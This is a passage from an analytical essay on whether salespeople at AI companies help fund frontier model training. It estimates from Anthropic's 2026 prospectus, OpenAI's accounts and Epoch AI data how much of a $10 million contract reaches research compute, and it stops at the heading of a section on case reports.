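Suppose the account executive signed a customer in 2025 who paid Anthropic $10 million for a year's use of its models. The funding premise depends on how much of that money was left for training, which outsiders used to work out from leaks. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company's October share prospectus gave outsiders their first largely audited view of its finances.

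### Revenue and costs in 2025

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers:

**gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue**

At an AI company the main direct cost is inference. What remains can pay for staff, experiments, training runs or advertising.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from reports in The Information, a technology news outlet. In December Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, implying expenses of $9.7 billion. It had spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch AI takes to mean all its R&D compute. A reported gross margin of 40% implies another $2.7 billion for inference. The remaining $2.9 billion went on staff and other expenses.

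For every dollar customers paid, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving them, 91 cents on R&D compute and 64 cents on other things, or $2.15 in all. Investors' money covered most of the gap, and it had covered a larger share of spending in earlier years. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), so customers could have paid for very little of the training in those years.

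The prospectus figures are close to Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic, which Epoch AI calls somewhat speculative. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, gives reported revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and compute and infrastructure spending of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of that year. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) reports that Anthropic earned 67 to 69 cents for each dollar it spent on infrastructure in the last quarter. Revenue in that quarter was about $2.04 billion, so compute must have cost roughly $3 billion, bringing the year's total to about $7.4 billion. Epoch AI's figures for research and inference add up to $6.8 billion, about 8% less.

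Anthropic's gross margin was about 41% if it spent the entire difference of roughly $600 million on research, but about 28% if it spent it all on serving customers.

### Why nobody can trace a dollar

Money is fungible, meaning any dollar can replace any other. If a company receives $60 from customers and $40 from investors, and spends $50 on inference and $50 on research, it could say that customers pay for all the inference and only $10 of the research, or that they pay for all the research and only $10 of the inference. Both descriptions fit the same accounts, and the company trains the same model either way.

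An AI company therefore can't clear its sales staff of complicity by earmarking their revenue for inference. An earmark only matters if it changes how much the company spends in total on each activity. If a customer insisted that $1 million of its fees go to safety research, the company could agree and move $1 million of other money from safety research to a training run.

Since no one can follow the dollar itself, one has to choose a rule for attributing it. The average-share rule treats all the company's money as one pool and assumes that every dollar in it pays for the same mixture of things:

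**research compute from a contract = contract price × R&D compute ÷ total expenses**

The other rule assumes that customers pay for their own service first, and counts what is left as available for research:

**money available for research = contract price × gross margin**

The second rule is usually better for questions of blame because it comes closer to measuring what the contract changed. Without the contract, Anthropic would have had $10 million less revenue but would not have had to pay to serve the customer. The average-share rule resembles the equal division of harm that Kagan dismissed as creative bookkeeping.

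### What a $10 million contract pays for

R&D compute was 42% of Anthropic's expenses in Epoch AI's 2025 figures, so the average-share rule assigns it $4.2 million of the $10 million contract. A gross margin of 40% leaves $4.0 million after the cost of serving the customer. By either method, about $4 million could have gone to research compute.

The close agreement is a coincidence. Epoch AI has firmer figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. The same arithmetic gives quite different answers for them:

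| Company and period | R&D compute as share of expenses | Gross margin after inference | Per $10m of sales, by average share | Per $10m of sales, after serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 40% | $4.2m | $4.0m |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 45% | 28% | $4.5m | $2.8m |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 67% | $5.9m | $6.7m |

MiniMax spent $38 million on inference against revenue of $53 million, leaving about 28 cents of each dollar of sales for everything else. Z.ai spent $9 million against revenue of $27 million, leaving about 67 cents. Each dollar of sales that a Z.ai salesperson brought in therefore left more than twice as much for other spending as a dollar brought in at MiniMax. Both companies still lost far more than they earned.

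For Anthropic, $4 million is best read as an upper estimate, because the money left after inference also had to cover salaries and other bills. If Anthropic divided it in the same proportions as the rest of its spending, research compute got only $2.3 million. But one more contract doesn't require another legal department or a bigger office, so most of the extra $4 million may have been available for research compute. Some of the salaries also went to researchers, whose work critics of frontier training object to as well.

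Sales through cloud companies leave less money for research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models to their own customers, and Strauss and O'Reilly put these sales at more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue. According to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which the consultancy Futurum Group wrote before the prospectus became public, Anthropic counts the customer's whole bill as revenue and records the cloud company's portion as a sales and marketing cost. That portion therefore doesn't reduce gross margin, but Anthropic still can't spend it on research. If a cloud company kept a fifth of the $10 million, for example, the money available for research would fall from $4 million to $2 million. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each partner, so outsiders can't calculate the reduction accurately.

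Discounts have a similar effect. If the account executive had cut the price by 10%, the customer would still have used $6 million of inference, and the amount left over would have fallen by a quarter, from $4 million to $3 million. Her influence over pricing can affect the research budget as much as the number of customers she signs.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final training runs, which produce the released models, used less than a quarter of R&D compute at the three companies it examined, including OpenAI and MiniMax. If Anthropic's share was similar, less than $1 million of the $10 million contract went to a final run.

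The estimates for individual models are rough. Epoch AI's median estimate for Hailuo 02, a MiniMax model, is $18 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, final runs would be about 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute (6% to 24% given the uncertainty). One of Epoch AI's reasons for its high estimate for Hailuo 02 is that the family brought in about a third of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training models that matter more commercially. If that is right, sales also influence which models a company trains.

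The other $3 million, which paid for experiments, should also count toward the account executive's contribution to the alleged wrong. Researchers use experiments to find out how to build a stronger model, so a critic of frontier training has nearly as much reason to object to them as to the final run. But R&D compute can also include experiments on making models safer, and to that extent the $4 million overstates her contribution.

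Her contract made up only about 0.2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and $4 million is about a thousandth of that year's spending on R&D compute. These shares are still much larger than one shopper's share of a chicken farm's revenue, and she may have signed several customers of this size.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic's finances changed so much in 2026 that the 2025 example is already a poor guide to a current salesperson's situation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that expense with revenue of $16.286 billion, both for the first half of the year. Revenue in those six months exceeded the company's entire computing cost, whereas 2025 revenue covered less than two-thirds of that year's cost.

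| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Share of revenue left after all compute | 28% | 52% | 42% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |

The compute figures combine inference with research, so dividing revenue by them does not establish a gross margin, as Sacra points out. They do give a rough minimum. If every chip had served customers in the first half of 2026, 45% of revenue would have been left after compute costs, or $4.5 million of a $10 million contract, before any payments to cloud partners. The true figure was higher to the extent that Anthropic used its chips for research.

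It could be much higher. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts the company's margin at 85%. If that is a gross margin for the whole business, inference took about $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion in the first half and left $6.5 billion for research and other uses. A $10 million contract would then leave $8.5 million after the cost of serving the customer. Because the amount left could range from $4.5 million to $8.5 million, the split between serving and research is the most important missing number in the case against commercial staff at Anthropic.

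Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but most of it doesn't reflect a shortfall in customer revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that $72.4 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of financial instruments and involved no cash. Most of these instruments were convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed the lenders became worth more, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The operating loss, which leaves out such revaluations, was $693 million.

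Cash flow is a better guide to who could have paid the bills. According to Tully, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half. By the end of September the surplus had reached $6.6 billion, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Cash flow can be positive during an operating loss because some expenses, such as paying employees in shares, use no cash.

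Part of the surplus was interest on investors' money held in the bank. Strauss and O'Reilly put Anthropic's interest income for the nine months at $2.4 billion, and American accounting rules normally count interest received as operating cash. Without it, the surplus would still have been around $4 billion. So in 2026 customers paid enough to cover the company's running costs in cash, including the research computing it recorded as an expense. This strongly supports the funding premise, at least as a description of where the money came from.

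Anthropic made another operating loss in the third quarter, of $567 million. In its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company explained that it had used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its longer contracts. It had also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Anthropic matched the donations with its own shares, so the charge used no cash. Without it, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

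More than half of the quarter's computing bill was for this short-term capacity. This matters because an extra sale can affect research funding differently from the average sale. Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute spending by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Between the second and third quarters, compute spending rose by 80 cents for each extra dollar. If Anthropic rented the expensive chips mainly to keep up with customer demand, the last contracts it signed left far less for research than its average gross margin implies. If it rented them for research, its customers' money helped pay for them.

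Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts also held revenue down by about $600 million between the two quarters. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, was still 15%, down from 19%.

According to the accounts, some 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74% of revenue in the year to September, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. Around 250 customers spent more than $10 million each. Enterprise sales staff therefore deal with the customers who provide most of the revenue, while growth staff work on the smaller but still large remainder.

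A salesperson deserves credit for only part of what her customers spend. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which on the usual definition means that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. Most of them pay for what they use, so a customer can sign for $1 million and later spend $9 million because a new model writes better code. Account executives and forward deployed engineers produced some of the increase, but the researchers who improved the model deserve at least as much credit for it.

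### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has relied more heavily on investors. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on inference in 2024, when its revenue was about $3.7 billion. If revenue had paid for inference first, the remaining $1.7 billion could have covered at most about a third of the R&D compute.

Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter article *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* implies a similar total for compute, because it puts OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 budget. On these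 figures, OpenAI spent around $17 billion on compute in 2025, more than its entire revenue.

OpenAI's revenue and losses both grew in the third quarter of 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the company "remains far off from profitability". Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), adds that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business with companies had doubled in the quarter and now supplied more than half of revenue.

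| Company and period | Revenue | Expenses | Revenue as share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $4.5bn | $9.7bn | 46% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $17.0bn | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | 97% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $34.0bn | 38% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026, without share-based pay | $10.0bn | $20.9bn | 48% |

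The two companies' latest figures are further apart than they look, because the Anthropic row includes share-based pay in expenses. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic's revenue was about 118% of its expenses.

OpenAI's sales can help fund its research despite these losses, though a salesperson there might argue otherwise. A company makes an operating loss when its total spending exceeds its revenue, and this can happen even if every sale brings in more than it costs to serve. On the 2024 estimates, OpenAI had 46 cents left from each dollar of revenue after inference. Investors paid for most of the research that year, but an extra dollar of sales would still have increased the money available for it. The charge of complicity against the salesperson would be weaker if there were evidence that serving her particular customers costs as much as they pay, or that investors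 would have made up any shortfall.

Run rates are a poor substitute for accounts in these calculations. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Its actual third-quarter revenue would come to $40 billion over a full year. An estimate of how much OpenAI's sales staff contributed would have been far too high if it had used the September figure.

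### Customers and researchers need the same chips

AI companies often have to wait for more computing power, although the arithmetic so far has assumed that a company with money can buy it at once. Anthropic typically signs contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that has leased its aircraft and must pay for them whether or not it fills the seats. A customer who signs today adds little to the company's supply of chips this month, but starts using some of that supply immediately.

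If the company has idle chips, serving the customer adds very little to its costs. Almost all of the $10 million is then available for other things, and the gross margin understates the sale's contribution to research. If all the chips are busy, the company has to take some from other users, who might be its own researchers. In that case, on the 2025 figures, the researchers lose $6 million worth of computing now and the company has $10 million to spend on computing later, so the sale slows research at first and then speeds it up.

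The later gain may be worth more than $4 million, because computing power gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that costs were plummeting as chips and software became more efficient. If the price of computing halved before the company spent the $10 million, the researchers would receive $20 million worth of computing at the earlier prices, after giving up $6 million worth.

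A critic who worries that the world has too little time to prepare for very powerful AI can't treat the two effects as equal and opposite, because a delay this year is worth something to her even if more research follows. But an account executive who says that her sales leave the laboratory with fewer chips has a weak defence, unless she expects the company to stop before it spends the money from those sales.

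The company may also take chips from other customers, for instance by limiting how much each of them can use. If a $10 million sale displaces $9 million of other sales, it adds only $1 million to revenue and hardly changes the serving cost. This is similar to Budolfson's buffer, except that the company has too little to sell rather than too much. When there is a long waiting list, a salesperson may have a much smaller effect on the research budget than one would infer from her commissions.

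Idle chips were probably rare in 2026. Axios reported that, even with record investment, the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet full demand. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter are consistent with a shortage. They also show that a company doesn't always have to choose between customers and researchers if it will pay enough for extra capacity.

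Growth staff who recruit free users may have the strongest case that their work slows research. Free users take up computing power and pay no subscription. OpenAI began showing advertisements in its chatbot in February 2026 to earn money from these users, among others. By August, according to Landymore, the company said advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, which is small compared with its costs. A growth manager who adds a million free users might therefore reduce the computing power available for research, unless enough of them later subscribe or their numbers help attract investment.

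Over a longer period, the competition for chips is a weaker defence, because growing customer demand gives a company a reason to order more of them. Anthropic did this as demand for its models grew, according to Epoch AI's account of chip users. Many of the chips that run a finished model can also train the next one, so chips first needed for customers may later be used for research. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was a little over four times as high, so it was earning more from customers for each chip it used. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is still growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. How much of that growth the sales staff caused depends on whether investors would have paid for the chips without the customers.

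## Funding records: whether investors would pay for training without the sales

The account executive can reply to these figures that her customers never kept the laboratory going. Anthropic spent far more than it earned until 2026, and OpenAI still does. Investors covered the gap, and if they would have covered a bigger one, her company would have trained the same models without her sales. She would then be like the bookkeeper at a varnish factory whose rich parent company covers any losses.

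Anthropic holds cash equal to most of what it has raised. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus gives nearly the same figures, while Tully puts the holding lower, at $122 billion. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that held more cash at the end of June.

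But by these numbers, Anthropic had used little of its investors' money. If it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion, it had spent $9.4 billion of that money since its founding in 2021, or about $19 billion on Tully's figure. Its revenue from the start of 2023 to June 2026 was about $21.3 billion, so customers had paid for between half and 70% of everything the company had spent. This estimate is rough because revenue and cash don't arrive at the same time. It also hides a change over the years, from investors paying for most of the early training to customers paying for most of the spending in 2026. Much of the investors' money also came too late to have paid for the models she was selling in 2025, since financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, by Parekh's account.

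The reserve bears more on future training. Suppose every customer had left on 30 September, when Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, a figure from Nolan that includes an unused credit line. Its third-quarter expenses were $17.5 billion. Of this, $2.0 billion was the non-cash donation charge, and about $2.5 billion was probably the cost of serving customers. The second figure assumes the same proportion of revenue as in the first half, when serving customers cost $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. (That proportion, 15%, fits the 85% gross margin discussed above, so $8.5 million is now the better estimate of what a $10 million contract left in 2026, before payments to cloud partners.)

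Without customers, the company would have spent around $13 billion a quarter. If its spending had stayed at that level, its money would have lasted nearly three years. But if spending on research computing had kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's compute spending, and other costs had stayed level, the money would have run out after about five quarters. Investors' money could have replaced sales for a while, but not for long enough to pay for the training the company was planning.

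### Laboratories with little AI revenue

Google and Meta don't depend on AI sales to train models, because they can pay for training out of advertising revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent, expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 (24/7 Wall St., 2026). That is more than four times Anthropic's yearly compute bill at its third-quarter rate, though the comparison is loose because Alphabet also builds data centres to rent to other companies, including Anthropic. Still, Alphabet could keep training Gemini if nobody bought it, so the objection is much stronger for a Gemini salesperson than for an account executive at Anthropic.

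A salesperson may not always be able to argue that investors would pay for training without her sales. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the five companies as a group would have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings, and lenders would want to know what the new data centres earn.

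Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised billions of dollars with little or no revenue. Some investors will therefore fund research on the strength of the researchers alone. But Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion a month on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so a few billion dollars would have covered only a month or two of that spending.

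Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, by Epoch AI's figures, when its revenue was $41 million, so investors must have paid for at least nine-tenths of that. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending $433 million on compute every four days. OpenAI comes closest to showing that investors will cover shortfalls on this larger scale. Its costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025, but it had $13 billion of revenue and was growing fast, and its investors knew that. No company in these records has raised tens of billions of dollars a year for training without either large AI sales or another very profitable business.

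### What investors were paying for

If investors pay because of revenue, a company's valuation should rise when its revenue does. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Its run rate, or recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, had passed $47 billion that month.

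Anthropic has since listed its shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that 980 million shares would go on sale at $83 each, with trading to start on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the total raised as $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares, so Anthropic itself raised $79.4 billion before fees. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

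| | May 2026 round | November 2026 listing |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $965bn | $1.5tn |
| Annualised revenue | $47bn | $68bn |
| Valuation per dollar of annualised revenue | $20.5 | $22 |
| New money for Anthropic | $65bn | $79bn |
| Share of the company sold for it | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The November revenue figure is the third quarter's revenue multiplied by four, so it isn't quite comparable with the run rate for May. Still, the valuation grew by 55% while revenue grew by about 44%, as one would expect if investors were paying largely for sales. But two dates aren't enough to establish this, and Anthropic's models also improved over those months, which could have raised both revenue and investors' hopes.

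Investors' reaction to slower sales growth is better evidence. In October they learned that Anthropic's revenue had grown by only 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then fell by about 4% on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as the company's future value. He thinks the fall was small because traders already knew that the company had been through a difficult period. Parekh found some investors discussing valuations of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from $2 trillion earlier. The news didn't change how good Anthropic's researchers were, so sales themselves seem to have mattered to investors, unless they took the slower growth as a sign that rivals' models had caught up.

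A few large investors have other reasons to pay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all bought stakes in Anthropic, and they also rent it computing power, use its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Some of what they invest comes back to them as payment for their data centres. Such an investor might put up with weaker sales than a pension fund would, which gives the account executive's objection some support. But this kind of investment can't sustain the whole company, because a cloud provider that only got its own money back would have spent heavily on chips and electricity for nothing. It too needs Anthropic to find paying customers eventually.

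*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls the overall process a compute feedback loop. Better models bring in revenue, revenue and the investment it attracts pay for more computing power, and the computing power is used to make better models. If this is right, part of the investors' money is there because of the account executive's work, so her work and their money are not rival explanations of how the company pays for training.

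### From one contract to the price of the company

It is tempting to put a number on this. At the May valuation, each dollar of run rate corresponded to about $20.5 of company value, so a contract worth $10 million a year corresponds to:

**$10 million × ($965 billion ÷ $47 billion) ≈ $205 million of valuation**

Anthropic sold 6.7% of itself in that round, and 6.7% of $205 million is about $14 million of new capital. The same calculation for the November listing gives about $12 million. Both amounts exceed the $8.5 million that might be left from the contract after serving the customer. By this estimate, the account executive's sale adds more to the research budget by attracting investment than through the customer's payments.

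The arithmetic is unreliable because it uses an average multiple to measure what one more contract adds. An investor pays for the profits she expects. If a contract renews at $10 million a year forever and leaves $8.5 million a year after the cost of serving the customer, with no other costs, it is worth $85 million to an investor who wants a 10% return. If the customer leaves after a year, it is worth less than $8.5 million. Most of the $205 million is therefore the price of expected growth, from customers the company hasn't signed yet and models it hasn't trained. A new contract is worth that much only if investors learn something new about growth from it.

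The calculation also implies that a laboratory with no revenue is worth nothing, but the backers of Safe Superintelligence evidently disagree. If investors would have paid $200 billion for Anthropic's researchers, models and computing contracts without any customers, revenue would account for only $765 billion of the May valuation, and the $10 million contract for about $163 million. Nobody knows what investors would have paid, but a higher figure would further reduce the amount attributed to the contract.

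A higher valuation also does not always bring in more money. A company often decides how much it needs and then negotiates the price. If Anthropic wanted to raise $65 billion in May whatever its valuation, an extra $205 million of valuation would have let it sell 6.734% of the company instead of 6.736%. Existing shareholders would have gained, but the research budget would have stayed the same.

Anthropic's first day of trading is an extreme example of a rise in valuation that did not immediately fund training. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. That was roughly $500 billion more than the night before, with no change in its customers. The gain went to shareholders, and none of it paid for chips that day. Anthropic can benefit later by selling new shares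 at the higher price or by paying staff with fewer of them. Its banks also had an option to buy another 147 million shares, worth about $12 billion at the listing price.

So the $14 million is a poor estimate of what one contract attracts, and the figure could be close to zero. It is a better guide to the sales force as a whole. If Anthropic's commercial staff had sold nothing, investors would hardly have valued the company at $965 billion or given it $65 billion in one round. Staff who handle the largest customers fall between these two cases. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the top five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $1.7 billion each on average, and an investor would notice if one of those customers left.

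### Contracts signed against future sales

A compute commitment is a contract that obliges a company to pay for computing capacity in future years. When Anthropic amended its prospectus in November, its commitments came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and Rijo reports that they run over the next two decades. Press accounts of the original filing had given totals from $542 billion to about $800 billion, partly because they counted different leases and later deals. The amount also kept growing, with the commitment to Google's cloud business rising from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the original filing and the amendment.

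Anthropic's reserves of $146.6 billion cover about 16% of what it has promised to pay under these contracts, and the money from the share sale brings this to about 25%. Future customers or investors have to supply the rest. Williams concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reports, and many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet delivered, about 1% of its later compute commitments. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and also that "we expect our revenue growth rate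 to decline over time".

This gives sales staff a more specific role in the financing than adding money to a research budget. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers onto non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in exchange for cheaper tokens. These contracts make the company's income more predictable and its compute commitments safer to sign. An account executive who persuades a customer to accept a three-year minimum may do more for future training than a colleague who brings in the same revenue month by month, even though the discount lowers the margin on each sale.

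Some of Anthropic's commitments are more binding than others. Tully examined seven arrangements worth $630 billion and found that about 70% of their value, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay that amount whether or not it uses the capacity. But at least one large deal could initially be cancelled. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share filing, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $45 billion if the deal ran to its end date, but less than $4 billion if it gave notice at once.

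Epoch AI's case study *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) offers the best evidence that funding comes before sales. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders had agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

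Companies other than Anthropic raised most of this money. Investors led by the fund manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy Google-designed AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. Broadcom, which gains when more of these chips go into use, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion for the buildings. The data-centre company Fluidstack rents the finished space and supplies it to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack can't pay the rent. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading laboratories' computing power.

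Lenders in this study put up five times Anthropic's annual revenue, which the account executive could cite in her defence. But they were lending against payments they expected Anthropic to make from future sales, and they had just watched its run rate rise from $1 billion to $9 billion in a year. Investors also wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee, where they had to rely on Anthropic alone, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom did guarantee. Some of that difference reflects who gets repaid first rather than the guarantee, but it suggests that lenders took the risk of disappointing sales seriously.

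The guarantees also differ from the support the varnish factory gets from its parent company. The parent pays to keep the factory running, whereas Broadcom has promised to protect the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and Anthropic would then lose the use of them for training. A critic of frontier AI might not be reassured, since the most likely buyer of the chips is another AI company.

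### Whether one sale triggers a purchase

AI companies buy computing power in very large amounts. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, equal to 3,800 contracts of $10 million each. The account executive's contract seems unlikely ever to be the one that leads the company to order another data centre.

The size of the order may not matter, however, as with Kagan's chickens. Suppose Anthropic orders another $38 billion data centre each time its revenue forecast rises by $38 billion, and the forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between one order and the next. Her contract then has a 1 in 3,800 chance of triggering a $38 billion order, so it adds an expected $10 million of computing power. If Anthropic orders in blocks of $2 billion, the chance is 1 in 200 and the expected amount is the same. Smaller blocks are realistic. The lenders in Epoch AI's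 study release their $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter alone.

This reasoning didn't apply to Budolfson's T-shirt printer because his sales were so steady. Anthropic's sales are much harder to predict. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has said that tiny changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different results, and that one to two years ahead "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide", according to 24/7 Wall St. Revenue of $68 billion a year reaches $191 billion after two years if it grows by 1% a week, and $235 billion if it grows by 1.2%. Nobody in the company can be confident that revenue will stop safely short of the next order, so the even spread in Kagan's calculation is a reasonable assumption here.

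The calculation is probably wrong to assume that Anthropic must spend another dollar on computing for each extra dollar of revenue. During 2026, its compute spending rose by between 32 and 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. If the extra revenue caused the extra spending, a $10 million contract would lead to about $3 million to $8 million in compute spending, some of which would go on serving customers.

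A large reserve reduces these figures only if the company would place its orders for capacity regardless of sales. Anthropic could easily absorb the loss of one $10 million customer, or of a hundred. But the reserve is small compared with its commitments, and a company that orders far more capacity than it can sell may go bankrupt. So although $146.6 billion protects the company from a bad quarter, the people who plan the orders still have good reason to let this year's sales guide the size of next year's order.

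Timing is a stronger defence for her than the reserve. Because Anthropic typically orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, a contract she closed in late 2026 could have had little effect on the long-term capacity arriving in 2027. Earlier sales helped to justify those orders, including some by people who may since have left. Her own sales help to pay for that capacity and influence what the company orders for 2028 and after. If sales fell short in the meantime, Anthropic would still have to pay for the non-cancellable capacity, so an account executive who resigned to slow down training could expect little effect until the company placed its next orders.

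## Case reports: how commercial aims changed releases and made users hard to leave

Even if an account executive's sales had no effect on the next order of chips, she and her colleagues could add to the danger in other ways. They can create deployment pressure, meaning commercial reasons to release a model sooner, more widely or with fewer checks. They can also create lock-in, meaning obstacles or attachments that make it hard for users to leave a product or for the company to withdraw it. The evidence for both comes mostly from case reports, which reconstruct single decisions from company statements, interviews and leaked messages.

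Case reports can show that commercial aims have overridden caution at AI companies at least once, but counting them would not show how often. Medical case reports have the same limit. If a patient gets a rash after taking a new drug, and gets it again the next time she takes it, her doctor has good evidence that the drug can cause a rash, but he can't tell whether this happens to one patient in ten or one in a million. Case reports about AI companies are also a skewed sample, because journalists investigate releases that went wrong. A product manager who delays a launch for a month of extra tests and then ships a safe, dull product doesn't make the news.

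### ChatGPT and Google's response

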